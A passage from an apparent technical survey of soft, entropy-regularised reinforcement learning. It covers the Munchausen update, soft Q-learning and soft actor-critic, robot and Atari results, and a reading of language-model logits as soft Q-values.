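However, the penalty can slow learning. With rewards of at most 1 and a small τ, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on errors is about 40 after 1,000 rounds with the penalty, compared with less than 1 for ordinary backups. Early errors also last longer, because they fade only as 1/k in a plain average, while ordinary backups discount them by γ in every later round. Fox and colleagues had made a related objection to Ψ-learning, an earlier method of this type by Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar. They argued that if early noise leads Ψ-learning to penalise a good action, it has to unlearn the penalty later. G-learning did better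 than Ψ-learning in their noisy grid worlds.

Neural networks may not produce errors that cancel. Each network usually starts from the previous one's weights and trains on much of the same data, so successive errors are likely to resemble each other. *StaQ* (2025) tested whether errors cancel in small versions of two standard control tasks, Pendulum and MountainCar, where the exact Q-values can be computed. As training went on, a weighted average of recent errors became smaller than the latest error alone. The errors therefore partly cancelled, but these tasks are far simpler than an Atari game, and the average may still not be close to zero.

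Adding an entropy bonus weakens the effect. Vieillard and colleagues show that the plain average becomes a moving average in which older errors count for less, and the error bound loses its better dependence on γ. With the entropy bonus alone, as in soft Q-learning, there is no averaging and only the latest error remains. They state that their analysis does not explain why entropy helps without the penalty on policy change.

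### The Munchausen update

The penalty is awkward to apply in a deep network. The new policy depends on the previous one, which depends on the one before, so an exact calculation would have to keep every past network. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, get the same effect by adding a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward. The target becomes

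r + ατ log π(a|s) + γ Σ π(b|s′) [ Q(s′, b) − τ log π(b|s′) ]

Here π is the Boltzmann policy for the target network's Q-values, and α is a number between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. The sum over b is the log-sum-exp, so α = 0 gives soft Q-learning. The name comes from Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Similarly, the agent uses its current guess about which actions are good as an extra learning signal. An optimal deterministic policy would add zero to the reward of the best action and minus infinity to the rewards of the others, so the best action would stay the same.

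The hidden penalty appears after a change of variable. Take α = 1, let Qₖ be the values after round k, and let πₖ₊₁ be their Boltzmann policy. Define

Q′ₖ = Qₖ − τ log πₖ

Subtracting τ log πₖ₊₁ from both sides of the update turns the left side into Q′ₖ₊₁ and removes the extra term from the reward. Replacing Qₖ by Q′ₖ + τ log πₖ inside the sum then gives

Q′ₖ₊₁ = r + γ [ Σ πₖ₊₁Q′ₖ − τD(πₖ₊₁‖πₖ) ]

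with the terms in brackets evaluated at the next state and averaged over where the action may lead. This is a backup with a penalty for changing the policy. The same substitution shows that πₖ₊₁ is the policy that maximises the bracket. The agent never has to store πₖ, because the Q-values already contain its logarithm.

For other values of α, *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the penalty on policy change has weight ατ and the entropy bonus has weight (1 − α)τ. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist used α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03 in their Atari experiments, so the entropy bonus had a weight of only 0.003. At α = 0.9, the moving average would reduce the standard deviation of independent errors to about 23% of its original value. In the same experiments, soft Q-learning without the added term did no better than DQN with the same optimiser, as the error-averaging theory would suggest.

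The added term also widens the gaps between action values, so a given error is less likely to reverse their ranking. For a Boltzmann policy, τ log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) minus the soft value of the state, so each update carries over a fraction α of the existing gap. For doors worth 1 and 0 and α = 0.9, the gap grows from 1 to 1.9, then to 2.71, and approaches 10. In general, the gap ends up 1/(1 − α) times as large. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist give this factor as (1 + α)/(1 − α), which would be 19 here, but their own update rule gives 10.

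Wide gaps alone do not ensure a high score. In Asterix, an older method called advantage learning produced larger gaps than the Munchausen agent but scored lower.

The practical version differs from the theory only in that Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist do not let τ log π fall below −1, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. This limit applies to any action whose Q-value is more than 1 below the soft value of its state. For those actions, the added term no longer matches the penalty on policy change, and the error-averaging bound does not cover the update.

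## Continuous actions: the algorithm and its results on robots

A robot's motors accept any torque or joint angle within a range, so the agent has infinitely many actions to choose from. The sum in the log-sum-exp then becomes an integral:

V(s) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) da

In an Atari game, the network outputs one Q-value per action, and the program adds up their exponentials. With continuous actions, the network takes a state and an action as input and outputs a single Q-value. Computing the integral that replaces this sum exactly would require running the network on every possible action. A grid helps little, because dividing each of eight motors' ranges into ten steps gives 100 million combinations for a single state.

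The Boltzmann policy has the same problem, because its density is exp(Q/τ) divided by this integral, exp(V/τ). Some general methods can draw samples without knowing the integral, but they evaluate the Q-function many times per sample, which is too slow for controlling a robot in real time.

Replacing the sum with an integral also allows entropy to be negative. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is below 1. The soft value can therefore fall below the best Q-value, which never happens with a finite list of actions. For example, with a one-dimensional action a between −1 and 1, Q = −10a² and τ = 0.1, the best Q-value is 0 but the soft value is −0.17. Entropy now depends on the action's units as well. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes every interval 57.3 times as wide, which adds 4.05τ to the entropy bonus at every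 step. Like τ log n, this constant can change whether the agent prefers to end a task.

The bound on lost reward, τ log n/(1 − γ), does not hold for continuous actions either. Its proof relies on entropy never being negative, but a policy that always picks one exact action has an entropy of minus infinity.

### Estimating the soft value

Haarnoja and colleagues made soft Q-learning practical with two neural networks. One estimates the soft Q-values, and the other, the sampling network, turns a state and random noise into an action. At every step, the agent feeds the current state and new noise to the sampling network, takes the resulting action, and stores the result in a replay memory of up to a million steps. It then updates both networks using 64 steps drawn at random from that memory.

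The program estimates the soft value of the next state by drawing K actions from some probability density q and computing

V(s′) ≈ τ log [ (1/K) Σ exp(Q(s′, aⱼ)/τ) / q(aⱼ) ]

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for sampling some actions more often than others. If q were the Boltzmann policy, every term in the sum would equal exp(V/τ), and one sample would give V exactly. With any other q, the estimate is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

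A uniform q is the simplest choice, but it works badly with many motors. In the one-dimensional example above, the actions that matter fill about 9% of the range. If the fraction were the same for each of eight motors, these actions would fill about four billionths of the space, and 50 uniform samples would almost certainly miss them. Haarnoja and colleagues used 50 samples but drew them from the sampling network once it had learned something. This requires computing the density of the network's output, which depends on how much the network stretches or squeezes the noise. That calculation often fails early in training, so they suggest starting with uniform samples.

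The target for the Q-network is then r + γV(s′). As in DQN, the Q-values used to compute V come from a target network, which was updated every 1,000 steps in most of the experiments.

### Training the sampling network

The sampling network has to produce actions in proportion to exp(Q/τ). Haarnoja and colleagues trained it with Stein variational gradient descent, a method that moves a group of samples until they match a target distribution. For M sampled actions aᵢ in the same state, the method moves an action a in the direction

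Δ(a) = (1/M) Σ [ k(aᵢ, a) ∇Q(s, aᵢ) + τ ∇k(aᵢ, a) ]

where both gradients are with respect to aᵢ. The kernel k(aᵢ, a) = exp(−‖aᵢ − a‖²/h) measures how similar two actions are. It equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width h depends on the typical distance between the samples, so it adapts to each state.

The first term moves the action towards higher Q-values by averaging the slope of Q over the samples, with more weight on nearby ones. The second term pushes the action away from its neighbours, with a strength proportional to the temperature. Without this term, all the samples near a peak would collapse onto the peak.

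Suppose two action samples lie at 0.4 and 0.6, on either side of a peak at 0.5, with Q = −10(a − 0.5)² and kernel bandwidth h = 0.1. The term that pulls the samples towards higher Q and the term that pushes them apart balance at a temperature τ of about 0.25. At τ = 0.1 the samples move towards the peak, and at τ = 0.5 they move apart.

The actions are outputs of a network, so the program uses the chain rule to adjust the network's weights and move the actions in the direction Δ. Most of the experiments used 32 samples per state.

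DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an earlier method for continuous actions, also trains a second network to follow the slope of Q. That network outputs a single action, and its training has no repulsion term. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that without this term, their method would train its network only to find the best action. DDPG was therefore a sensible comparison, although the two methods also differ in their backups.

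### The 2017 experiments

In the simplest test, a point moved on a plane with four goals placed symmetrically around its start. The trained soft policy went to different goals on different attempts, and reached all four across them. When the point was between two goals, the Q-function had two separate peaks, and the sampling network chose actions near both. DDPG went to the same goal every time.

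In the second test, a simulated swimming snake earned a reward equal to its speed, forwards or backwards. It earned a larger reward if it swam forwards past a finish line. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming forwards, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target through a maze with two passages that looked the same at first, one of which was blocked. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

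Both methods also received the same added exploration noise, so the difference cannot come from only soft Q-learning having randomness. But the numbers are weak evidence, because the paper describes only "several runs" per method. With five runs, 20% would be a single run. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the soft backup from that of a sampling network that can continue to sample two different options.

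The final experiment tested whether a soft policy is a good starting point for learning a more specific task. The four-legged robot first trained in an open space, with a reward for speed in any direction. After soft Q-learning it ran in a different direction each time, while after DDPG it always ran the same way. Training then continued in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, the soft policies learned these tasks faster than DDPG did from scratch. DDPG with the same kind of pretraining is a fairer comparison, and it did poorly because the robot first had to unlearn running in one direction.

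Randomness was useful here only as a starting point. The specific tasks in the second phase called for a nearly deterministic policy, so Haarnoja and colleagues cut the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001 within 20 epochs. In the first phase, lower temperatures made the robot cover more ground but along less varied paths.

### Soft actor-critic

The sampling network is the weak point of this method, because both the actions and the value estimates depend on how well the network matches the Boltzmann policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) avoids this problem by not requiring an exact match. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that most later work uses.

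SAC has a policy network (the actor) and a Q-network (the critic). The actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each motor. The program draws a random number from each curve and passes it through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1. Because the resulting distribution has a known formula, the program can compute the probability density of any action it draws.

The critic's target needs only one such action a′ in the next state:

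r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′|s′) ]

On average, the bracket equals the policy's expected Q-value plus τ times its entropy. The identity behind the log-sum-exp also holds for integrals, so this average is τ log ∫ exp(Q/τ) da minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actor's policy and the Boltzmann policy. SAC therefore estimates the soft value of its current policy, while soft Q-learning estimates the soft value of the best possible policy.

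The actor is trained to minimise the average of

τ log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)

This is the same divergence multiplied by τ, apart from a term that contains the difficult integral. The program can ignore that term because it does not depend on the actor. Since each action is a smooth function of the actor's outputs and random noise, the program can backpropagate the gradient of Q through the action to the actor's weights.

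The 2018 paper proves that alternating these two steps, with each run to completion, leads to the best policy in the chosen class when there are finitely many actions and values are stored in exact tables. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and makes only a small update in each step.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a bell curve has only one peak. If two equally good groups of actions are far apart, an actor that covers one of them perfectly loses only τ log 2 in soft value. This is usually better than covering both with a wide curve, which would also cover the bad actions in between. SAC thus loses the ability to keep several options open within one state, which had motivated the sampling network.

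SAC also trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. This counters overestimation and is unrelated to entropy.

### Tuning the temperature

A fixed temperature is hard to choose because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. The right value can even change during training, as the agent learns to earn more. In the 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues instead fix a target H̄ for the policy's average entropy and let the program find the temperature. After each batch, it updates

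τ ← τ − η [ H(π) − H̄ ]

where H(π) is the policy's average entropy over the batch and η is a small step size. If the policy is more random than the target, the temperature falls, and if it is less random, the temperature rises. Doubling every reward leads the program to about twice the temperature, which leaves the policy unchanged.

The temperature update comes from a constrained problem in which the agent maximises ordinary reward while keeping its average entropy at or above H̄. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Because the constraint applies to the average, the policy can be precise in some states and more random in others. The theory assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the update worked in practice.

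*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the usual target entropy as minus the number of action dimensions, or −8 for a robot with eight motors. An entropy of −1 for one motor is that of a uniform choice over a width of 0.37, out of a full range of 2. The policy therefore stays somewhat random however much it learns. The designer still has to choose a number, but a target entropy means roughly the same thing across tasks, while a temperature does not.

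### SAC on simulated and physical robots in 2018

The 2018 paper compared SAC with four other methods on simulated robots, with five runs each. The four were soft Q-learning; DDPG; TD3, an improved version of DDPG with two critics; and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that learns only from its newest data. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the hardest. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged Ant or on two versions of a humanoid.

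Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final scores. Part of that gap may come from the evaluation, in which SAC took its average action while soft Q-learning kept its exploration noise, so random actions lowered only soft Q-learning's scores.

The same paper reports two experiments on physical robots. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without first training in simulation. It trained only on flat ground but could then walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy bonus for this robustness, but they did not train the robot without the bonus, so the experiment can't confirm this.

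In the other experiment, a three-fingered hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve to a given position. Learning from camera images took 20 hours. When the program received the valve's position directly, learning took three hours, compared with the 7.4 hours other researchers had reported for PPO on the same task.

### Legged robots in 2025 and 2026

PPO nevertheless became the standard method for legged robots. Researchers now train these robots by simulating thousands of copies at once, which produces new data so quickly that SAC's ability to reuse old data matters less. SAC was also unstable in this setting until recently.

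In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with a version of SAC called FastSAC. FastSAC learned to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, while the simulator pushed the robot and varied its mass and friction. PPO learned much more slowly and struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. The researchers then ran FastSAC policies on a physical G1, which completed a dance of more than two minutes.

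An earlier version of FastSAC was unstable, partly because it explored too much. The new version starts with a temperature of only 0.001 and limits the standard deviation of the actions. Seo and colleagues found that tuning the temperature automatically always worked better than fixing it. The best entropy target was 0 for walking and minus half the number of action dimensions for copying human motion. Both targets made the policies more random than the standard target would have.

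*FastDSAC* (2026) also describes policies transferred directly from simulation to a physical G1. One made the robot walk backwards under joystick control, and another made it squat, carry an object, walk and squat again. The paper credits the result to both the learning method and a mature procedure for varying the simulator during training.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested SAC on seven legged robots over rough terrain, in simulation only. They kept the reward functions that others had designed for PPO. Their version matched PPO on the five four-legged robots and did better on the two humanoids. Three of the problems they fixed had little to do with entropy:

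- The simulator allowed much larger movements than the robots needed, and SAC's early random actions filled the whole range. They set the limits from the robots' joints and started with a small standard deviation.
- The simulator stops each episode after a fixed time. SAC had treated this like a fall, as though no reward could follow.
- News of a reward travelled back only one step per update. They used targets that cover five steps.

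Seo and colleagues found that FastSAC trained much faster than PPO, while Sabatini and colleagues found that their SAC trained more slowly. Sabatini and colleagues argue that the gap will be hard to close, because SAC needs larger networks and many more updates for each step of data. The reward functions may explain part of the difference between the studies, since Seo and colleagues wrote their own, with fewer than ten terms. Sabatini and colleagues also saw more variation between runs with SAC than with PPO, and some high-scoring humanoid policies produced unnatural movement.

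In the largest recent comparison, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of training the critic. They trained about 27,000 agents on fourteen simulated tasks, drawing settings at random instead of using the best ones for each method. Predicting only how much better each action is than the average brought no improvement. Targets that cover several steps of replayed experience helped, most clearly with continuous actions, even though older policies had produced the data. The random settings were drawn from near a configuration tuned for standard SAC, so if anything the test favoured standard SAC. All the variants kept the same entropy bonus, so the study does not measure what the bonus contributes.

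### How much of the success comes from entropy

SAC differs from older methods in several ways. In *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) changed SAC's components one at a time on six simulated robots, with ten runs each. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Version of SAC | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Swimmer |
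|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,013 | 5,820 | 15,254 | 5,532 | 8,081 | 114 |
| One critic instead of two | 1,601 | 1,888 | 15,701 | 1,163 | 768 | 143 |
| No tanh on the actions | 6 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 108 | 28 |
| Layer normalisation added | 2,368 | 5,613 | 13,074 | 7,349 | 8,146 | 99 |
| Larger networks | 2,486 | 3,188 | 16,528 | 7,495 | 8,255 | 118 |

With only one critic, SAC lost about 90% of its score on Humanoid and almost 80% on Ant, even though it kept its entropy bonus. Its score rose slightly on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the two tasks that do not end when the robot falls. Furuta and colleagues suggest that overestimated values make the agent explore more boldly, which does severe harm only when a fall ends the episode.

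Removing the tanh function was even worse, possibly because of the entropy bonus. The entropy of a bell curve grows without limit as the curve widens, so without tanh the agent can keep increasing its bonus by making its actions more random. Furuta and colleagues replaced tanh with a penalty for out-of-range actions, but the penalty did not prevent this.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, raised SAC's score on Ant by a third. This put it ahead of MPO, a rival method that had beaten standard SAC on this task by 6,584 to 5,532. The ranking of two algorithms can therefore depend on an implementation detail that is not part of either one. These tests show that the entropy bonus alone is not enough for good results, but they don't show how much it adds, because none of them removes it.

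Comparing FastSAC with FastTD3 is a closer test of the entropy bonus, which FastTD3 lacks. FastTD3 trains a deterministic policy and adds random noise to its actions, and Seo and colleagues gave it most of the same improvements as FastSAC. Like FastSAC, it learned to walk within 15 minutes and beat PPO, so most of the advantage over PPO does not depend on entropy. FastSAC was slightly better in several walking tasks and clearly better at the long dance, which Seo and colleagues tentatively attribute to better exploration. Even this difference might come from how the two methods add randomness rather than from the bonus in the backup.

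### When the bonus misleads the agent

Tasks that demand precision are a harder test. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) begins with a small example. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state, where the agent picks again. In the good state, the reward is 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

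At τ = 1, the soft agent prefers the bad state because the range of acceptable actions there is ten times as wide. The wider range adds log 10 ≈ 2.30 to the state's soft value, which outweighs a difference of 2 in reward. This is the continuous version of the example with ten worthless buttons. The preference reverses once the temperature falls below about 0.86.

The soft-optimal policy at τ = 1 chooses the bad state a little less than 60% of the time. SAC's bell curve cannot divide its probability between the two halves of the range in that way. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the example, the centre of the curve settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO learned the right choice.

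They then prove that such traps can be arbitrarily bad. Given any decision problem with continuous actions, they insert an extra state before each possible next state. In the extra state, part of the action range leads to the original next state, and the rest ends the task. By choosing the widths of the two parts and the final reward, they can give the extra state any soft value without changing which policy earns the most reward. Adding these states throughout the problem makes the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem.

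The bound τ log n/(1 − γ) rules this out when the list of actions is finite. Continuous actions have no such bound, because the range of good actions can be arbitrarily narrow. The theorem shows that traps exist at a given temperature, but not how common they are in real tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO in six simulated control tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a small four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well with a simplified model of the physics but always failed with a realistic one, while PPO succeeded with the realistic model.

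To find out why, they trained a second Q-network on SAC's own data without the entropy bonus. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the plain Q-values had a small region of good actions that steered back and braked, and PPO chose an action there. The soft Q-values were higher for steering further off the path, because the policy was highly random in the states that followed and so received a larger entropy bonus.

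The same distortion helped the hopping robot. SAC made the robot lean forward when the plain Q-values were higher for a safer pose, and this risky move led it to a better way of hopping.

The most direct evidence comes from a modified SAC that keeps both a soft and a plain Q-network, and has the actor follow the plain values where the two differ greatly. It corrected most of the mistakes on the vehicle and the quadrotor, so the bonus was at least partly responsible for the mistakes there. Zhang and colleagues do not offer it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values across all actions is unrealistic for robots with many motors. They also warn that it may lose some of the bonus's benefits.

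The comparisons with PPO are harder to interpret because PPO and SAC differ in much more than entropy. On legged robots, Sabatini and colleagues closed a similar gap while keeping the entropy bonus, by correcting the action limits and the handling of timeouts. They say it is still an open question when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

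## Discrete actions: results in Atari games and language models

With a finite set of actions, a program can compute every soft backup exactly. An experimenter can then replace the maximum with a soft version and change nothing else in the agent, so Atari games isolate the effect of the soft backup better than robot tasks do.

### Changing only the backup

Song and colleagues made this one change in DQN and in double DQN, on six Atari games. Every agent used the same ε-greedy exploration and DQN's original settings, and trained for 200 epochs, with five runs each. In the table of average test scores, the Boltzmann and mellowmax columns give the best score from three temperatures (1, 0.2 and 0.1) for each game. The last column uses 0.1 for every game.

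| Game | DQN, maximum | DQN, Boltzmann | DQN, mellowmax | Double DQN, maximum | Double DQN, Boltzmann at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 | 10,578 | 11,191 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 | 2,294 | 2,546 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 | 96,373 | 104,049 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 | 285 | 304 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 | 5,524 | 6,588 |
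| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 | 5,695 | 6,254 |

In DQN, the Boltzmann backup scored higher than the maximum in all six games. Its scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of three temperatures. If all three were equally good, the highest average would overestimate the true score by about 0.85 standard errors, or roughly 13 points in Breakout and 620 in Seaquest. The actual differences between the two backups are 90 and 3,976 points, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain them.

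The gap in Asterix is mostly due to the collapse of the baseline, whose Q-values exploded during training. Its final score of 197 is no better than random play, which scores 210 according to *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024). Double DQN did not collapse, so it is a fairer comparison. DQN with the Boltzmann backup still beat it in every game, by 61% in Asterix and by 7% to 42% in the others.

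Adding the Boltzmann backup to double DQN helped less. At a temperature of 0.1, it raised the score in all six games, by 6% to 19%. Each gain is less than two standard errors, but if the backup made no difference, the chance of all six being positive would be only 1 in 64. This comparison also uses the same temperature for every game, which avoids the problem of choosing one separately for each.

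A poorly chosen temperature can lower scores far more than a well-chosen one raises them. In Seaquest, double DQN scored 6,254 at a temperature of 0.1, 2,701 at 0.2 and 272 at 1, compared with 5,695 for the hard maximum. In Qbert, however, 1 was the best of the three temperatures. Using this backup in a new game therefore requires either searching for a temperature or choosing a low one and accepting a small gain.

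Mellowmax scored higher than the Boltzmann backup in three games and lower in the other three. Mellowmax's convergence guarantee, which the Boltzmann backup lacks, made no visible difference to the scores. Song and colleagues also tried using mellowmax to choose actions during training, and it performed much worse.

### Plain soft DQN and the Munchausen agents

Vieillard and colleagues ran a wider test on 60 games, with 200 million frames of play per game and three runs per agent. They tested two agents that are easy to confuse. Their soft DQN replaces the maximum with the log-sum-exp. Their Munchausen DQN also does this and adds a multiple of the chosen action's log-probability to the reward, which penalises policy changes from one update to the next.

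Soft DQN beat the original DQN, but so did ordinary DQN with a newer optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. The original DQN uses RMSProp, while Vieillard and colleagues used Adam in all their new agents. Changing only the optimiser made DQN competitive with C51, a more elaborate agent. Soft DQN did no better than DQN with Adam at either temperature they tried, 0.03 and 0.003. They included 0.003 to make the comparison fair, because it matches the weight of the entropy bonus implicit in the Munchausen update.

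The Munchausen agent had clearly higher mean and median scores than soft DQN. At a temperature of 0.03, the two agents differ only in the log-probability term added in the Munchausen agent, so the ablation isolates the effect of that term. The evidence from these games therefore supports the penalty on changing the policy, but not the plain log-sum-exp backup.

Differences in formula and temperature may explain why softening helped Song and colleagues but not Vieillard and colleagues. Song and colleagues used the Boltzmann average, while Vieillard and colleagues used the log-sum-exp, which is never below the maximum and so can't reduce overestimation the way the Boltzmann average does. Vieillard and colleagues' two temperatures for soft DQN were also lower than any that Song and colleagues tried, and at 0.03 the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most 0.087, even with 18 actions. Song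 and colleagues used RMSProp, and some of their gain might disappear with Adam, since a better optimiser may already fix part of what the soft backup fixes.

The next table compares the Munchausen agents with standard ones, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. C51 and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. Rainbow adds to C51 targets that cover several steps and a replay memory that samples surprising experiences more often.

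| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| Munchausen DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
| Munchausen IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

Munchausen DQN beat DQN in 53 of the 60 games, but it also had the benefit of the better optimiser. The two IQN agents share their settings, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the Munchausen update. Munchausen IQN beat IQN in 40 games, with a median improvement of 8.7%, compared with 45% for Munchausen DQN over DQN. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) reports a similar pattern on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, where the Munchausen update seemed to help DQN but not IQN.

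All these agents explored with the ε-greedy rule. Vieillard and colleagues also let Munchausen DQN act with its own Boltzmann policy, with mixed results. A new network's Q-values are close to zero, so the Boltzmann policy starts out almost uniform even at a temperature of 0.03. In the racing game Enduro, the agent using this policy never found a reward and learned nothing. An ε-greedy agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small the margin, and this was enough to earn some reward. In Seaquest the Boltzmann policy did better, perhaps because it chooses actions with high Q-values more often when it explores. Over all the games, the Boltzmann version had a slightly higher median score than the ε-greedy version but improved on DQN in fewer games.

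Scores from different papers are hard to compare because small changes to the rules can affect scores more than the choice of algorithm does. In their main tests, Vieillard and colleagues sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random and did not end an episode when the agent lost a life. In Asterix, Rainbow scored about 18,000 under these rules and about 350,000 under the older, easier ones.

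### Recent Atari agents

At least one strong recent agent, Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), still uses the Munchausen update. Clark and colleagues presented BTR at a 2025 conference. The update, with the same settings as in 2020, is one of six components that BTR adds to Rainbow. BTR's average over the middle half of its scores on 60 games was 7.4, where 1 is human level, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. It matched or beat the human score in 52 of the games and trained on a desktop computer in under 12 hours.

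The Munchausen update cannot account for most of this gain, since Munchausen IQN scores only 2.2 on the same measure. When Clark and colleagues removed BTR's components one at a time on a set of five games, the larger image-processing network had by far the largest effect.

The BTR paper's most detailed figures on the Munchausen update come from Phoenix, a shooting game in which the player must dodge many projectiles. Removing the update lowered BTR's score from 330,000 to 184,000 and the average gap between the two best Q-values from 0.282 to 0.055. The share of states in which a single training step changed the preferred action rose from 3.8% to 11%. The agent also became more sensitive to random actions. When 1% of its actions were random, it scored 70,000 without the update and 194,000 with it.

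This agrees with the theory that the added log-probability widens the gaps between actions, making their ranking harder to change. But Clark and colleagues treat the soft target and the added log-probability as one component, so their test does not isolate the effect of the soft target. Phoenix is also a favourable example, because they single it out as a game of fine control, where the update had a strong effect.

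Two other agents in their comparison, MEME and Dreamer-v3, score higher than BTR, at 9.6 each. MEME's network has a memory of earlier frames. Dreamer-v3 learns a model of the game and has about 70 times as many parameters as BTR. These agents differ from BTR in so many ways that their higher scores provide little evidence about soft targets. Not all recent Q-learning agents use soft targets; Nagarajan and colleagues' agent, also from 2025, relies on double Q-learning instead.

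BTR still fails in games where rewards are hard to find. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and 1 in Venture, where Rainbow scored 500 and 1,537. Clark and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a component designed for exploration.

### Writing text as a decision problem

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the corresponding decision problem, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with the new token at the end. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete, for example 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Every answer ends, so the discount factor can be 1.

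Developers usually want the trained model to stay close to the model they started from. They therefore use the soft objective that penalises distance from a reference policy, with the original model as the reference π̄. The backup is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log Σ π̄(b|s′) exp(Q(s′, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. As with any reference policy, the best policy weights the reference probabilities by exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Papers on language models often write β or η for the temperature.

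Text has a property that most games lack: the chosen token completely determines the next state. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this to remove the recursion. Dividing the backup by τ and taking exponentials turns the sum of rewards into a product, and repeating this to the end of the answer gives

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = the average of exp(R/τ)

Here R is the total reward from this token onwards, and the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. The formula is exact for text because all the randomness comes from the model, but in a game with random events it would credit actions for luck.

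Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 80% of the time. It then reaches the right answer in half of its attempts with A and a tenth of its attempts with B. If p is the chance of success, the formula becomes

Q = τ log(1 − p + p exp(1/τ))

At τ = 0.5 the two methods have soft Q-values of 0.717 and 0.247, and the best policy chooses A 39% of the time. At τ = 0.1 the values are 0.931 and 0.770, and that share rises to 55.5%. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how the soft value generally moves between the reference model's average result and the best possible result as the temperature changes.

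Lowering the temperature further has almost no effect on the choice of method. The share of A approaches 55.6%, the proportion of the reference model's correct answers that use A. The policy still uses B because it can also adjust the later tokens, so that both methods can lead to a correct answer almost every time. The choice between them then depends only on the penalty for departing from the reference model.

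### Reading a model's outputs as Q-values

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and picks tokens with probability proportional to exp(logit). This is a Boltzmann policy at a temperature of 1, so the logits can naturally be treated as soft Q-values. *Spectral Souping* (2026) points out that the best policy's logits are the reference model's logits plus the soft Q-values (divided by τ in the notation used here).

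The idea predates the current wave of work on reasoning. In 2022 Han Guo and colleagues trained a model's logits as soft Q-values, to generate text when good examples are scarce. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proved that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates the formula behind this result:

Q(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s)

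The proof is short if a plain entropy bonus replaces the reference model. We can choose any values V(s) that are zero at the end of an answer and define Q by the formula. The token probabilities add up to one, so the log-sum-exp of these Q-values equals V(s). The soft Bellman equation then holds at every token if the reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′).

The theorem guarantees that some reward fits the model, even if its weights are random, so that reward may not measure anything a developer wants. To make the logits useful as Q-values, the developer still has to train them on a chosen reward.

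### Steering a model without retraining it

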